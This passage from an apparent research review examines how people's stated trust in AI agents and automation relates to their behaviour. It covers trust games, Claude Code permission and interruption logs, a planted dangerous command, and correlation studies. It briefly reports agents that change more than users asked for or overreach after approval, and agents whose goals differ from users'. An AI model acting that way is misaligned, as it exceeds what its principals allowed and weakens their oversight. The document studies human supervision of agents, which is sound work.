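In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) gave the AI's earnings to a real person. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played several games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on another participant's behalf. In the trust game, each player had 5 units and the sender could pass on 2, which the experimenters tripled. When senders knew who would decide, 74% trusted a human and 62% trusted ChatGPT.

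Schniter and colleagues' robot also played for a human beneficiary, but people did not send it less than they sent humans. One likely reason is that they knew the robot copied human returns, whereas senders had to guess what ChatGPT would do. Dvorak and colleagues also had each participant make separate choices for a human and for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. Participants' caution towards ChatGPT was reasonable, because it returned little. When they could not tell whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards humans.

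In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) described the other player to 400 US residents as either a human or an AI agent, and as either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them". Each participant had 10 tokens.

| Stated goal | Sent to human | Sent to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Best for you | 6.31 | 6.32 |
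| Best for them | 4.85 | 3.47 |

A stated conflict of interest reduced the amount sent to humans by about 1.5 tokens and the amount sent to AI by nearly 3. People may assume that even a selfish human has some sense of fairness, but may take the same description of a machine literally. The evidence that the drop was larger for AI is modest (p = 0.04), and each token was worth only a penny.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz also described the other player's skill at the game as either 1/10 or 10/10. People sent more to skilled players (5.56 tokens against 4.89), with no evidence that this difference depended on whose side the player was on. This is odd, because an opponent's skill is no reason to trust it. People make the same mistake when they trust the booking agent because it is good at finding flights, even when they know its aim.

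Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, tested whether a more humanlike chatbot earns more trust. They had 2,400 people in six countries chat with a version of GPT-4o about everyday subjects and then play a trust game with it for real money. The more humanlike versions used a name, emojis, a varying response speed or a warmer manner. People found the most humanlike version more human, but it received almost exactly as much money as the least humanlike one. The results ruled out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

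However, participants had also been told that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points. Taken literally, this means it would return nothing, however friendly its style. A friendly style might have had more effect if participants had known less about the AI's motives. Self-reported trust did not rise overall either, although it rose in Brazil and fell in Japan with one of the humanlike versions. The self-report questions were partly about the accuracy of the chatbot's information rather than its willingness to share money.

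### What the amount sent measures

If a person expects the partner to return a share r of the tripled money, then:

expected final amount = 10 + (3r − 1) × amount sent

Each unit sent raises the expected total when r is above one third and lowers it when r is below one third, so someone who cared only about the expected total would send all 10 units or none. A person who sends 6 must be influenced by something else, such as caution about losing money, generosity or a feeling that 6 is a decent amount.

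Karpus and colleagues' results show that players' choices can follow their beliefs about their partner only loosely. From their counts, 89 first players predicted that their partner would betray them, and 54 of those cooperated anyway. Cooperating earns the first player more points on average if the chance of a fair response is above 30/70, or 43%, so some may have cooperated because they put that chance between 43% and 50%. Some may also have guessed carelessly, since the researchers did not pay for accurate predictions. Generosity could explain the 23 who had human partners, but it is less convincing for the 31 whose partner was an AI that gained nothing from the points.

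*The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* notes that the sender faces two things at once: a chance to keep everything without the partner having a say, and dependence on a partner whose response is uncertain. Researchers can separate these with two control games:

| Game | What happens to the money sent | Main influences on the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | The partner decides how much of the tripled amount to return | Beliefs about the partner, attitude to risk, generosity |
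| Risk-only lottery | A random draw decides the return, and no partner gains or loses | Attitude to risk |
| Dictator game | The partner receives the tripled amount and cannot return any | Generosity |

Suppose Nadia and Piotr each send 6 units in the trust game. Nadia also puts 6 into the lottery and gives nothing in the dictator game, while Piotr puts 1 into the lottery and gives 5. Nadia seems comfortable with risk and Piotr seems generous, so neither transfer is strong evidence of trust in the partner. Researchers can compare people who made similar choices in the lottery and dictator game, but they should not simply subtract those amounts from the amount sent, because the motives may not be additive.

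The lottery is most useful if its odds match the returns that people expect from their partner. Any remaining gap reflects how they feel about depending on the partner's decision. Some people, for example, mind being cheated more than being unlucky. When the partner is a machine, researchers also need to ask participants what they think its program does, because a low amount could mean either that they dislike depending on machines or that they expect this one to keep everything.

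Schniter and colleagues' robot without a beneficiary comes close to a lottery, because it drew its returns at random and nobody gained from what it kept. People sent it as much as they sent humans, so generosity and fear of betrayal either had little effect on the amounts sent to humans or cancelled each other out. Adding a human beneficiary raised the average amount sent by only 7 cents. This suggests that generosity had little effect, though the groups were too small to exclude a difference of about a dollar. Cox (2004), which Schniter and colleagues cite, concluded that both generosity and expected returns lead people to send money.

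A dictator game with an AI partner is also a useful check on the experiment. If nobody receives the AI's earnings, money sent to it is wasted. Participants who still send some may have misunderstood the rules or may have done so out of politeness.

### One transfer and a long task

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) argues that the trust game resembles most work with language models, because a person delegates a task and the model determines how far to repay their trust. The comparison fits the moment when a developer hands over a task, but it leaves out the developer's ability to watch the agent, check its work and stop it afterwards.

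A sender in the trust game cannot undo the transfer or supervise the agent, as someone delegating work might. Someone might refuse to send money to an agent but happily let it edit files, because they can undo the edits. Someone else might delegate a large task and then watch every step. Researchers cannot tell from the amount sent whether people trust the agent or their own ability to catch problems. Returning money also takes no skill, so the game provides little evidence about how people judge an agent that may be incompetent, pursuing a different goal, or both.

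A one-round game also cannot show how people's choices change with experience. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues had people play ten rounds, each time choosing whether to invest 10 points in one of two new candidates. When labels showed which candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, people who invested chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds but only 42% in the last five. They had learned that the bots returned more, about 19 of the 30 points compared with 12 for humans.

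Without labels, people chose bots and humans about equally often throughout and kept underestimating the bots' returns. Experience therefore improved their choices mainly when they could tell whether a partner was a bot or a human. In an earlier study using a repeated game, Wu, Paeng and colleagues (2016) found that people cooperated with humans and robots at similar rates but came to trust the robots more completely.

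Even these repeated games reveal the outcome after every round, but someone supervising a coding agent may not find a problem for hours. A test closer to that situation would let people invest one unit per round for 20 rounds, pay a small fee to see the returns whenever they wanted, and withdraw at any time. The partner could return half of the tripled money for ten rounds and then gradually keep more. Researchers would record how often people checked before the change and how many rounds after it they withdrew.

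## Records of people supervising deployed agents

Companies that run coding agents already hold records much like those the 20-round game would produce. Their logs record when users check the agent, stop it or give up checking, over months of work on the users' own projects. But nobody assigned these users to conditions, so their behaviour is harder to explain than it would be in an experiment.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

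Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the agent from the farming trial. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users could turn on full auto-approval to let it act without asking, and could interrupt it while it worked.

People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

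If both trends measure trust, the first suggests that trust grows with experience and the second suggests that it shrinks. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Supervising this way takes enough trust to leave most actions unread.

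We can calculate how much of the rise this change could explain. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve actions manually and at another when they don't, and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. Then:

interruption rate = (manual share × manual rate) + (automatic share × automatic rate)

The total would go from 5% to 9% as the automatic share goes from 20% to 40% only if the manual rate were 1% and the automatic rate 21%. A gap that wide is possible but seems unlikely, so something else probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may know better when to step in, and may also take on harder tasks that need more of their input, neither of which would mean that they trust the agent less.

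The result also depends on what counts as an intervention. Anthropic's interruption rate covers only people who cut in while the agent is working, but refusing a permission request also stops the agent. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users refuse about 3% of requests. If a manually approved turn brings six requests (an invented figure), about 17% of such turns include a refusal. Adding refusals to interruptions would then give an intervention rate of about 18% of turns for new users and about 19% for experienced users. By this estimate, the two groups intervene about equally often, and experience mainly changes when they intervene.

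Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they had less to correct and could have intervened less without any change in trust.

The agent's own behaviour also affects how often users interrupt it. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Each question gives the user a chance to redirect the work without interrupting. Two users who trust their agents equally could therefore have different intervention rates because one user's agent asks more questions.

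### Why people interrupt

Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. These were the most common:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
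| To change the requirements partway through | 5% |

The last three reasons, which make up 19% of interruptions, have little to do with trust. The largest category includes both corrections, which imply some doubt about the agent's work, and missing context, which the user may only have forgotten to mention. The second category combines agents that have frozen with agents that are doing too much, and only doing too much suggests that the agent's priorities differ from the user's.

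When asked directly, developers talked more about the agent's direction and scope. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their main reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%).

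These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's. The survey counts developers, who could give several reasons, so a problem someone has once a year counts as much as one they have every day. Developers may also be more likely to remember an agent that rewrote half a project than one that hung for a minute. But the survey does separate agents that change too much from agents that are slow. Changing more than the user requested is close to a goal mismatch, because the developer would object even if the changes were flawless.

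### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In its August 2026 post, Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many people approve prompts without reading them.

The 97% approval rate can't show this by itself. If one prompt in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%, and real users would be slightly too strict. The contrast with plans is more informative, because a general level of trust in the agent would not predict such different rates.

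People may reject plans more often than commands because they read plans and skim commands. But rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for changes, and users may care more about what the agent does than how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of planning decisions but only 20% of execution decisions. Someone with firm views on what to build and few on which commands to run would reject many plans and few commands, even after reading both in full.

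People are also asked about only some of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The 97% excludes the actions these users approved in advance, so the share of the agent's actions they let through is even larger.

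### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people notice a bad request by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

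Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Sampling error is a minor concern, since the 95% interval for the overall rate is about 11.5% to 15.7%.

The testers' approvals are harder to interpret. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a command wiped the disk. They also knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. This may have made some more careful and led others to assume that nobody would let them do real damage. A developer with a year's work on the machine might refuse commands more often.

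Anthropic was also justifying a product change, since the post announces that an automated check will replace most permission prompts by default. A poor result for human reviewers supports that decision. There is no particular reason to doubt a simple count recorded by a vendor, but a replication by someone with no stake in the answer would be valuable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When the agent overreached, someone had usually given it explicit approval first.

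Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so the 13.6% hit rate has no false-alarm rate to compare it with. Some of the 143 may have refused prompts more or less at random.

The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was the same throughout. But testers may have gradually learned that nothing in this environment could hurt them. It is also unclear from the post whether the vendor chose the position of the planted command at random. If the position depended on how fast people worked, testers who met the command after 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Randomly assigning each tester, before the session, to meet the command at either the tenth or the sixtieth prompt would remove this doubt, as long as everyone reaches the sixtieth.

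### Habit, fatigue and trust

Someone who has approved 50 harmless prompts has learned that pressing a key makes the work continue, and may press it at the fifty-first out of habit, without any opinion of the agent. Trust also grows through good experience and leads to approvals, so researchers cannot use the approval rate to distinguish trust from habit.

But habit and trust should respond to different changes. Researchers could switch to an unfamiliar agent halfway through a session, announcing the change clearly but keeping the prompts identical. People who were approving out of trust should become more careful, while those approving out of habit should carry on. Keeping the same agent but changing the layout of the prompts should weaken the habit but not the trust. Both tests could use the planted command.

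Some users know that they are not checking what an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes people who allow all actions and accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Developers weigh the same kind of effort when deciding whether to read a file, but here the decision is repeated until checking no longer seems worth it. Reading a prompt may not help much, because a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

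Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about such decisions and surveyed another 115. How closely people scrutinised an agent depended on their trust in it, but also on time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The researchers advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

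The best field evidence for habit comes from code review, in which a person checks a proposed change before it enters a shared project. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The typical change stayed the same size. Because the study compares reviewers with their own earlier behaviour, sceptical reviewers leaving cannot explain the trend.

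The study attributes the pattern to reflexive approval under a growing workload. Growing trust in agents would also produce more approvals and fewer comments on agents' work alone. The size of a change is a poor measure of its quality, and reviewers may have had good reason to relax. However, reviews took about 3.5 times as long to arrive even though people seemed to spend less effort on them, which fits workload better than trust.

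*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) tested a further prediction, that the language of reviews should deteriorate if reviewers stop thinking. It found a habituation-like trend in approvals but no decline in the writing. This is evidence against mindless approval, though reviewers may still have been looking less closely.

### What people report while using an agent

Two small studies asked people about trust and also observed them at work. In one, the think-aloud study *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* by Ma and colleagues, 20 professionals rated how involved they usually stay when working with an agent, from 1 (leaving everything to the agent) to 5 (full human involvement). Two researchers then used the same scale to rate how involved each person had been in the data-science test.

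The 12 participants with less data-science expertise overestimated their involvement by 1.08 levels on average. Seven overestimated it and none underestimated it. The eight experts were close to accurate on average. One designer rated their own involvement 4, while the researchers rated it 2. The designer had sent only two prompts in the whole session, mostly text copied from the task description.

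The comparison is a little unfair, because people rated themselves on their usual work. A designer may be closely involved in design but not know how to be involved in statistics. Still, the session did little to change how people saw themselves, since only four of the 20 changed their rating afterwards.

Participants also answered four questions about trusting the agent and being comfortable delegating to it. Their scores correlated with how confident they later felt in the result (0.68) and how satisfied they were with using AI (0.53), but not significantly with how complete or valid the work was. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. The participant with the lowest trust score, another designer, said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." They still left much of the work to the agent,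 so a log of the session would show that they relied on it heavily but not that they were uncomfortable doing so.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience of agents that act. After each of five tasks they gave ratings from 1 to 5:

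| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the person thinks the agent did a decent job but wishes it had not acted without permission. One student objected despite having told the agent to send the email once it was written. A researcher reading the log would see an instruction carried out without interruption and would normally count it as successful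 reliance.

The students also rated the email as the least successful task, so weaker emails may explain some of the lost trust. Email quality is a less likely explanation for the much larger gap in the last column. The students didn't much want the agent to ask before checking their assignment, the task with the highest stakes, probably because the agent only gave advice and they would submit the work themselves. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with synthetic files, a test email account and a single agent that happened not to offer previews.

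Differences between actions may explain why people want to approve them and then approve 97% of them. An email to a professor reaches another person and cannot be unsent, while most commands in a coding session are invisible to others and easy to undo. A user could sensibly want a prompt before the email is sent and find prompts for the commands a nuisance.

### Stated trust and use among developers

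Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
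| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports that 87% of respondents trust AI output, compared with 31% the year before. Most of that increase probably comes from the new answer options. In 2025, respondents could say that they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and 46% did, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). A developer who believes nothing an AI tool produces until they have tested it might well have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind.

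That answer, the most popular one, describes a situation that requires little trust because people can check the work. The share of people who trust AI with important decisions is 6.6%.

Use is much higher than this, with about 80% of respondents using AI for at least an hour a day. These totals don't prove that many developers rely on tools they distrust, because the 12.3% who don't trust AI for most tasks could all be among the 20% who use it less. Stack Overflow publishes individual answers, so researchers can check the overlap. Its smaller March survey, *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), gives slightly better evidence that many people use AI every day despite their doubts. In that survey, 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users.

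Stated trust and use look more consistent when the survey separates kinds of work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. People seem to use AI most where they can judge its output, which fits their answers about trust, although some employers may also forbid agents from touching live systems.

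The respondents chose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own site and mailing list. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that the respondents may not represent developers in general. It also notes that the question about AI use and the method for identifying professional developers both changed in 2026, so comparisons of use between years need care too.

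### What the logs leave out

Logs of experienced users include only people who kept using the agent. Anthropic's figures on auto-approval and interruptions cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the analysis appeared on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day and may have been unusually keen from the start.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 new users are cautious and use auto-approval in 10% of their sessions, while the other 20 are bold and use it in 60%, so the average is 20%. If all the bold users stay but only 13 of the cautious ones do, the average rises to about 40% although nobody has changed their behaviour. A loss that heavy would be extreme, but a smaller one could still account for part of the trend. *Habituation at the Gate* avoids this problem by following the same people over time.

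The work people give agents also changes. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while running software, analysing data and writing documents became more common. The length of a turn also varies with the user. Prompts from people Claude rated as novices at the task led to about five agent actions each, compared with 12 for experts. If the turns of new and long-standing users differed in the same way, new users who interrupted 5% of turns would interrupt once per 100 actions, and long-standing users who interrupted 9% would interrupt 0.75 times. Interruptions would then rise with experience when counted per turn but fall when counted per action. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task is different from time spent with the product, but it shows why researchers should report both rates.

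The agent improves while people are getting used to it. A person's 750th session comes months after their first, often with a newer model, so it is hard to tell from logs whether changes in their behaviour come from growing familiarity or a better agent. People who check less may be responding correctly to the improvement.

Default settings also affect the figures. Because manual approval was originally the default, part of the early rise in auto-approval may be people changing the setting to suit a preference they already had. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to make sessions without routine prompts the default on most individual and team plans. A user who left the setting alone went from approving each action to letting most through. Anyone comparing logs from before and after the change should therefore look separately at people who chose their own setting.

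Much supervision involves neither approvals nor interruptions. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began overseeing their agents when configuring them and planning the work, and later verified the results. A developer who writes strict instructions, gives the agent a spare copy of the project and tests everything afterwards might never interrupt it, and so would look very trusting in the log.

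Finally, the logs do not show whether the agent's goals differed from the user's. The analysts in the farming trial mostly adopted their agent's preference, which a coin flip had assigned, and a record of their sessions would have looked like smooth cooperation. In Anthropic's data, a low interruption rate could mean that agent and user wanted the same thing, or that they wanted different things and the user didn't notice. Sorting interruptions by cause does not help with the second case, because the user never interrupted. To measure how people respond to a mismatch, researchers need to know that one exists, either by creating it or by finding out what the user would have chosen without the agent.

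## How closely self-report and behaviour agree

Company logs record what users do but not how much they trust the agent, while much academic research relies on self-report without measuring behaviour. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies of trust and the uncanny valley, the unease people may feel towards agents that look almost but not quite human. None of the studies objectively measured trust in an agent that participants were dealing with. In 46 of them, researchers measured trust, or something close to it, only by self-report. The other seven added an objective measure, such as the money participants sent in a trust game, but in five of these, participants reacted only to pictures or imagined situations, and the remaining two assessed the agent's competence.

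Research on automation has done better, and enough studies contain both measures for reviewers to compare them.

### A low average correlation

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, which covers reliance, compliance and switching the automation on. The average correlation across people was low, so those who trusted the automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

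Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, is an earlier version of the review and reports an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence across 14 articles. Trust therefore accounted for about 2% of the differences in dependence (0.15 squared). If both measures follow a bell curve, a person with above-average trust has about a 55% chance of above-average dependence, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

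The average combines very different results. Patton lists 25 correlations, which look like this when sorted by type of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Number of correlations | People in each | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 9 | 25 to 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| Compliance | 10 | 58 to 360 | −0.22 to 0.45 |
| Switching the automation on | 6 | 6 to 23 | −0.23 to 0.71 |

All nine correlations with reliance are positive, with an average of 0.21. Trust may be more closely related to leaving a machine alone than to obeying its alarms, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because several of the correlations come from the same participants. The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from only six people and is not statistically significant, since a correlation in a group that small has to reach 0.81.

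One article supplies five of the 25 correlations and half the participants, and its sample sizes suggest that it counts the same 360 people more than once. Without it, the average correlation, weighted by sample size, falls from 0.16 to 0.10. The exact average is therefore uncertain, but it is small under any reasonable method of averaging.

Some individual studies found a closer link. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a simulated ship with an imperfect automated adviser. Trust and compliance correlated at 0.45, a result also in Patton's list. The researchers call this low because it leaves about 80% of the variation in compliance unexplained. One of their five questions asked whether participants had followed the advice. If the trust score included that answer, the correlation partly compares what people did with what they remembered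 doing.

With conversational AI, however, the link between self-reported trust and behaviour was weak. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured reliance by whether people changed a decision after talking to an AI system. Of the kinds of trust it measured, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance, and the effect was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, p = 0.04).

### When the automation gets better or worse

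Patton and Wickens also compared conditions instead of people. In experiments that varied how often the automation was right, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as much as it raised dependence. The comparison uses effect sizes, so it does not depend on the units of either measure. For example, if making an adviser right 90% of the time instead of 70% raised average trust by 0.8 standard deviations, dependence would typically rise by about 0.4.

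This is compatible with the low correlation across people. When an adviser improves, everyone may trust and use it more, even if the people who trust it most are not the ones who use it most.

Behaviour may respond less because people have settled into a way of working, or because their own judgement limits how much they defer. Pharmer and colleagues describe a general finding that people depend more on automation as its reliability rises, but by less than the improvement warrants. The ratings may also respond too much. Participants who notice that an adviser has improved can easily guess what answer would make sense when a researcher asks about trust.

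*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports the opposite pattern in data from 80 online participants, who judged whether pictures contained more blue or orange squares. After participants gave their first answer to each picture, an automated aid gave its own answer, and they could then change theirs. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others.

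Average trust, which participants rated every ten trials, did not change significantly in either group. The switch rate, however, tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse. Neither trend was significant alone (p = 0.15 and p = 0.05), but the two trends clearly differed. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance, which may also explain why their trust changed so little.

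The switch rate can rise with the aid's accuracy even if people become no more willing to take advice. Suppose people's first answers are right 70% of the time. When they disagree with the aid, they switch 20% of the time if they were right and 40% of the time if they were wrong, because they tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. If the aid is right half the time, people are wrong in 30% of disagreements and the switch rate is 26%. If the aid is always right, they are wrong in every disagreement and the switch rate is 40%. Flat trust ratings would then describe people's attitude correctly, since their behaviour changes only because they are wrong in a larger share of disagreements.

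### Seventeen Army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, looked for the link in trained operators. Seventeen US Army aviators, with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours, completed four simulator trials of about five minutes each. In each trial, they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor a system and answer communications at the same time.

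Automation was available for every task. Pilots could switch it on on their own initiative, which the researchers counted as delegation, or in response to a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped, which counted as compliance. The researchers measured reliance as the time the automation stayed on. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two. Pilots answered a six-item questionnaire on trait trust before they began and the 12-item Jian scale after every trial.

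Trait trust predicted state trust (p = 0.047), but neither predicted how long pilots left the automation on. The p-values for reliance were all above 0.48, and the p-value for state trust and compliance was 0.386, which is also far from significant. The report's summary wrongly lists all the p-values for automation use as above 0.48.

Delegation depended heavily on the type of task. Pilots switched on the automation without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. The automation's reliability, either 70% or 90%, had no significant effect on how much they used it. They may not have noticed the difference while doing four tasks at once for five minutes.

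With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between trust and use were 0.15, as in Patton's review, a study of this size would detect it only about 9% of the time. It would miss even a true correlation of 0.5 nearly half the time. The results therefore make a very strong link unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one. Repeated trials add some information about state trust, but the study still has only 17 trait scores.

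The contrast between trust and workload is also a little unfair, because workload could change from one task to the next, giving the researchers up to 272 observations to detect its effect. The one significant result for trust is fragile too, since it implies a correlation of about 0.49 between trait and state trust, barely above the threshold for significance.

### Watching the automation

People who trust a machine more should, in theory, look at it less. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* by combining three experiments in which automation handled a monitoring task. Participants who trusted the automation's performance more looked at that task less often. Trust in its process or purpose was not linked to where they looked.

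Eye tracking may therefore measure people's confidence that a machine works, but not their confidence that it has the right goal. A traveller who suspects that the booking agent favours certain airlines might not watch it any more closely, since watching it search would reveal little about its goals. Three experiments are not enough to settle this, but they are a reason not to use gaze alone to study goal mismatch.

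Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring and suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. This is a lot to conclude from three correlations, two of which come from the same 35 people and the other from six people. Patton also left out a study of 45 people that found a correlation of +0.35, because its participants clicked to get more information instead of just looking. A click takes more effort than a glance, which is a good reason to separate the two, but leaving the study out largely determines the result. Weighted by sample size, the average correlation is about −0.27 without that study and −0.04 with it.

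Patton describes two experiments in which participants spent less time looking at an automated task as their workload rose. Their trust stayed the same in one experiment and fell in the other, so a researcher who took less looking time as a sign of greater trust would have been wrong both times.

### Causes that affect only one measure

Ratings and behaviour can diverge because they measure different things. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in an agent that looked more human, but its appearance did not change how far they followed its advice, which depended on how good the advice was. With the table-clearing robots, changing the order of the objects led people to intervene less, but their ratings stayed similar. A factor that changes only one of the two measures weakens the correlation between them.

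Self-report and behaviour will agree when the same cause acts on both. In the search for gunmen, people reported more trust in a robot that adopted their priorities and agreed with it more often, but they agreed more mainly because the robot had learned to recommend what they already wanted.

Self-confidence is another reason why trust alone predicts so little. Patton's own three experiments support Lee and Moray's proposal that people weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in doing the task themselves. A skilled operator might rate their trust at 80 out of 100 and their ability at 90, and leave the automation off. A beginner might rate their trust at 60 and their ability at 40, and switch it on despite trusting it less than the skilled operator does.

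People may also rely on something they distrust because they have no better option. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students while they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but said they often avoided asking teaching assistants for help for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI heavily because it was private and always available. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option", despite considering it terrible at maths.

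That student had to choose between a doubtful answer and no answer, so even low trust was enough. Another said they could check the AI's mistakes privately, which also reduces the need for trust. In both cases, low trust is consistent with high use. Pal and colleagues propose that judgements of competence drive trust while social factors drive reliance, so each may operate independently. Eight interviews can show that this happens, but not how common it is.

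The students also reported their own reliance, which nobody observed. Asking people what they do is still self-report, even though it differs from asking whether they trust an agent. Verí, who recommends measuring trust and reliance separately, describes a questionnaire that sorts people's use of generative AI into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Its answers need checking against logs because people can misjudge their own behaviour. In the data-science test, the less expert professionals overestimated how involved they stayed.

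### How noise weakens a correlation

Two measures of closely related things can have a low correlation simply because one or both are noisy. A measure's reliability, which has nothing to do with the reliability of the automation, is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. It runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. If the errors in the two measures are independent:

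observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

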